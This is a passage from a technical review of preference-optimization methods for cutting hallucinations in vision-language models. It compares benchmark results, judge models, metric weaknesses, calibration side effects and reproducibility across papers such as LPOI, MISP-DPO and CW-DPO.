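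When a reviewer asked about this, the reply was that MISP-DPO followed the same evaluation procedure with a different judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, while the mDPO paper "appears to use a different GPT model". The reply added that comparisons within the MISP-DPO paper remain sound because the same judge graded every method.

The judge is a plausible cause, because a judge that overlooks invented details gives every model a higher score. GPT-4.1-mini found hallucinations in 51% of the untuned model's answers, while GPT-4o, the judge in the LPOI paper, found them in 65%. But the two judges graded different sets of answers, so some of the gap may also come from the answers. A change in the prompt format, length limit or sampling method can change what the model writes.

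Baseline scores also vary between papers when no model judge is involved. On Object HalBench, untuned LLaVA-1.5-7B named an object that wasn't in the image in 49.7% of descriptions in the LPOI paper, 54.7% in the mDPO paper and 55.7% in Kim and Yoon's paper on JoMPO. The highest and lowest figures differ by 18 descriptions out of 300, about the same as LPOI's lead over mDPO on this model.

The developers' assurance about comparisons within a paper is reasonable, but different papers still reach different conclusions. mDPO does better than DPO in the first two rows of the table and worse in the third. The training data also changed between these experiments, so the table doesn't establish whether the judge caused the reversal.

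The developers could distinguish between the two explanations with little effort by saving each model's 96 answers and having both judges grade them. Blume and colleagues similarly used a second judge for their video captions.

### What the scores reward

The share of descriptions that mention an absent object depends on how many objects each one names. Suppose each mention has a 6% chance of being wrong. A description that names ten objects then contains at least one error 46% of the time, and one that names five contains an error 27% of the time. A model can therefore lower this share by more than 40% by naming half as many objects, without identifying objects any more accurately.

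Two other measures help to detect this. One is the share of named objects that are absent from the image, which doesn't automatically fall when the model names fewer objects. The other is coverage, but Pesaran zadeh and colleagues warn that a model can raise it by naming more objects, even if some are wrong. The two therefore need to be read together.

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, LPOI lowered the share of named objects that were not in the image from 26.1% to 14.6%, while coverage on AMBER rose slightly, from 49.8% to 51.9%. Shorter descriptions are therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement over the untuned model. LPOI's advantage over mDPO in the share of absent objects is smaller, at 14.6% against 16.0%.

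POPE has a different weakness. It takes the correct answers to its yes/no questions from COCO's image annotations, some of which are wrong. If 5% of these answers were wrong, a model that read every picture perfectly would score 95%, and one that was right 90% of the time would score 86%. Errors may also be more common for one answer than the other, in which case a model could gain a little just by favouring "yes" or "no".

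POPE differences in this field are often small enough for such errors to matter. MISP-DPO raised the score by 1.0 point on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.3 on the 3B model. On LLaVA, every trained version scored below the untuned model's 84.37, including MISP-DPO at 83.94. The paper nevertheless presents its POPE results as further confirmation of the method's advantage.

The near-zero WildVision baseline that distorts MISP-DPO's average gain on the 3B model also makes that average hard to reproduce. The WildVision reward rose from −0.1 to 8.6, which taken literally is a gain of 8,700% and would push the average over all nine measures to nearly 1,000%. The published average is 19.9%, which implies that the developers counted the WildVision gain as about 108%, but they don't explain how. For the other two models, a plain average of the nine percentage changes reproduces the published figures exactly.

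### General ability, newer models and medicine

The SMPRO paper includes no hallucination benchmarks. The LPOI paper includes no tests of general ability, so readers cannot tell from it whether the method weakens the model's other skills. This is a real risk, since DPO and some of its extensions have lowered scores on general benchmarks.

Reviewers raised the same concern about MISP-DPO, so its developers added SEED-Bench results. LLaVA gained 2.21 points there, but Qwen2.5-VL-3B gained only 0.33 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B only 0.05. The two Qwen results are better evidence that the training did no harm than that the gains "transfer to broader multimodal objectives", as the developers wrote. The area chair, who oversaw the reviews, recommended the paper but still wanted tests on MME, MM-Vet or MMMU, a set of university-level questions about images.

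MISP-DPO's average gain was also largest on the oldest model, LLaVA-1.5, from 2023. Wadhawan and colleagues saw the same pattern with their VaPR data. Newer models make fewer of the mistakes that this training corrects, so they have less to gain. Researchers still use LLaVA-1.5 to compare their results with earlier work, but its gains are a poor guide to what a developer would gain with a current model.

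Zhang, Cai and colleagues, in *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models*, used a much larger model, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. Their method, CW-DPO, has two stages. The first is a modified form of SFT on three quarters of the data. The second is DPO on the rest, with a weight $c$ on the rejected answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_w - c\,\Delta_l)\big), \qquad c = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar\ell_l - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right).$$

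Here $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers, $\bar\ell_l$ is the rejected answer's average log-probability per token, and $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ and $\tau$ are settings. As the rejected answer becomes very unlikely, $c$ falls towards zero and training stops pushing that answer down. Zhang and colleagues blame DPO's instability on such answers, which the model has already learned to avoid.

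Each preference pair contains a good caption and a version of it that GPT-4o slightly altered. The CIDEr scores in the table measure how closely a caption matches captions that people wrote.

| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | CIDEr on COCO | MMMU (%) | MMBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 128.8 | 70.2 | 84.9 |
| SFT | 136.5 | 71.8 | 86.2 |
| DPO | 136.9 | 71.1 | 84.9 |
| GRPO | 138.2 | 72.8 | 86.9 |
| CW-DPO | 142.6 | 74.6 | 89.6 |

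On this model, plain DPO gained 0.9 points on MMMU and nothing on MMBench, less on both tests of general ability than SFT, which trains on good answers alone. CW-DPO gained 4.4 points on MMMU and 4.7 on MMBench, but part of each gain came from its first stage. Without the preference stage, the model scored 72.9 on MMMU and 86.7 on MMBench, so the preference stage added 1.7 of the points gained on MMMU and 2.9 of those on MMBench.

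Zhang and colleagues average all scores over five runs, which is better practice than using a single run, but they don't report the spread. Training on captions surprisingly improves answers to university-level questions by more than four points, and they don't test why. Each pair contains one rejected caption, so the results show that preference training can help a strong model, but not whether ranking several answers would help it more.

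The same paper reports a side effect that the hallucination benchmarks don't measure. In an experiment on 10,000 simple captions, plain DPO raised the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 0.12 to 0.25. The DPO-trained model often gave more than 80% of the probability to a single token. With CW-DPO, the error stayed between 0.08 and 0.10. A model could thus do better on MMHal-Bench while becoming more confident in its remaining mistakes.

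Medicine is a harder test of whether the gains carry over, because medical images are unlike the everyday photographs in most of this training data and mistakes can do more harm. In *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared nine versions of DPO on two medical models, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision. Models trained with existing DPO methods often misread the image, so they built preference pairs aimed at those misreadings as a proof of concept. This remedy changes the data, which also made the larger difference in several of the comparisons of pairs and lists.

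### Hallucination scores and human preference

DPO was introduced to train models on human preferences, but most of these benchmarks measure whether a model hallucinates. People care about that, and they also want useful and complete answers.

WildVision comes closest to measuring preference because its 500 questions come from real users, although a model picks the winning answer. The MISP-DPO paper includes both kinds of test, so it shows whether they agree. CHiP, one of the methods that paper compares with MISP-DPO, combines DPO with a comparison between images.

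| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B: hallucination rate (%) | LLaVA-1.5-7B: WildVision wins (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: hallucination rate (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: WildVision wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 51.0 | 17.0 | 18.1 | 69.2 |
| DPO | 37.5 | 18.4 | 11.5 | 68.6 |
| CHiP | 34.0 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 66.4 |
| MISP-DPO | 32.3 | 20.6 | 11.5 | 68.4 |

A lower hallucination rate doesn't guarantee that users would like the answers more. CHiP cut LLaVA's hallucination rate by a third, but LLaVA's wins on WildVision fell from 85 questions to 61, a drop of about two standard errors. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, every method in the paper reduced hallucination but won slightly fewer WildVision comparisons than the untuned model. Most of these drops are within the noise, and MISP-DPO's is only four questions.

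MISP-DPO improved both measures on LLaVA and on the smaller Qwen model, where the win rate rose from 46.6% to 52.4%. Plain DPO reached 51.2% on the smaller model, so the extra images account for six more wins out of 500. The developers acknowledge that scoring with GPT models may introduce bias or inconsistency when answers differ only slightly.

Human evaluations are rare in this work, and some don't measure preference. In LPOI's human evaluation, the task was headed "Choose a Response with Less Hallucination". The evaluation is therefore a useful check on the automatic hallucination scores, but it can't show whether people prefer LPOI's answers.

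The sample is also small, with 40 image-question pairs from each benchmark. If there were no ties, one method would have to win at least 27 of the 40 for the result on that benchmark to be significant at the usual 5% level. The human test of caption chains used 100 videos per comparison and left the advantage of ranking over DPO uncertain.

Several of these methods don't get their training preferences from people either. SMPRO orders its answers by how much noise is in the image, and LPOI orders its images by how much of an object is covered. MISP-DPO does use human corrections for its pairs of answers, but a program chooses the images. These orders are reasonable guesses about which answer or image is better, but only tests with people can show how well they match human preferences.

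### Repeating the experiments

mDPO gives some idea of how well results in this field survive a change of hands, because the developers of LPOI and MISP-DPO both reran it for comparison. Pesaran zadeh and colleagues followed the original set-up, with training data from the same sources. In the original paper, mDPO lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions that name an absent object from 54.7% to 35.7%. In the rerun, it fell from 49.7% to 30.7%. The baselines differ by five points, but the improvement is 19.0 points both times.

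In the rerun for MISP-DPO, which used human-corrected pairs from RLHF-V, mDPO did worse than plain DPO on eight of nine measures with the same LLaVA model. mDPO's advantage therefore seems real but dependent on the data.

The papers on LPOI, MISP-DPO and SMPRO do not compare these methods with one another. After a reviewer pointed to LPOI as earlier work, the MISP-DPO paper added two other baselines that the reviewer had asked for, but not LPOI. Swetha and colleagues compare SMPRO with SeVa and with methods that use human or model feedback, but not with LPOI or MISP-DPO, the two image-ranking methods.

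LPOI is probably the easiest of the three to reproduce. Its developers released their code and trained their 7B and 8B models on one GPU each. SMPRO came out in March 2026, so other groups have had little time to test it. Anyone who tries will have to guess the steepness of the sorting network and decide which sign the extra penalty should have.

CW-DPO is similarly unclear about its first stage, which is supposed to stop the model from making bad captions too unlikely. The printed formula instead adds a penalty when bad captions are too likely. A researcher working from the paper alone could follow either the formula or the explanation, and the two would train the model in opposite directions.
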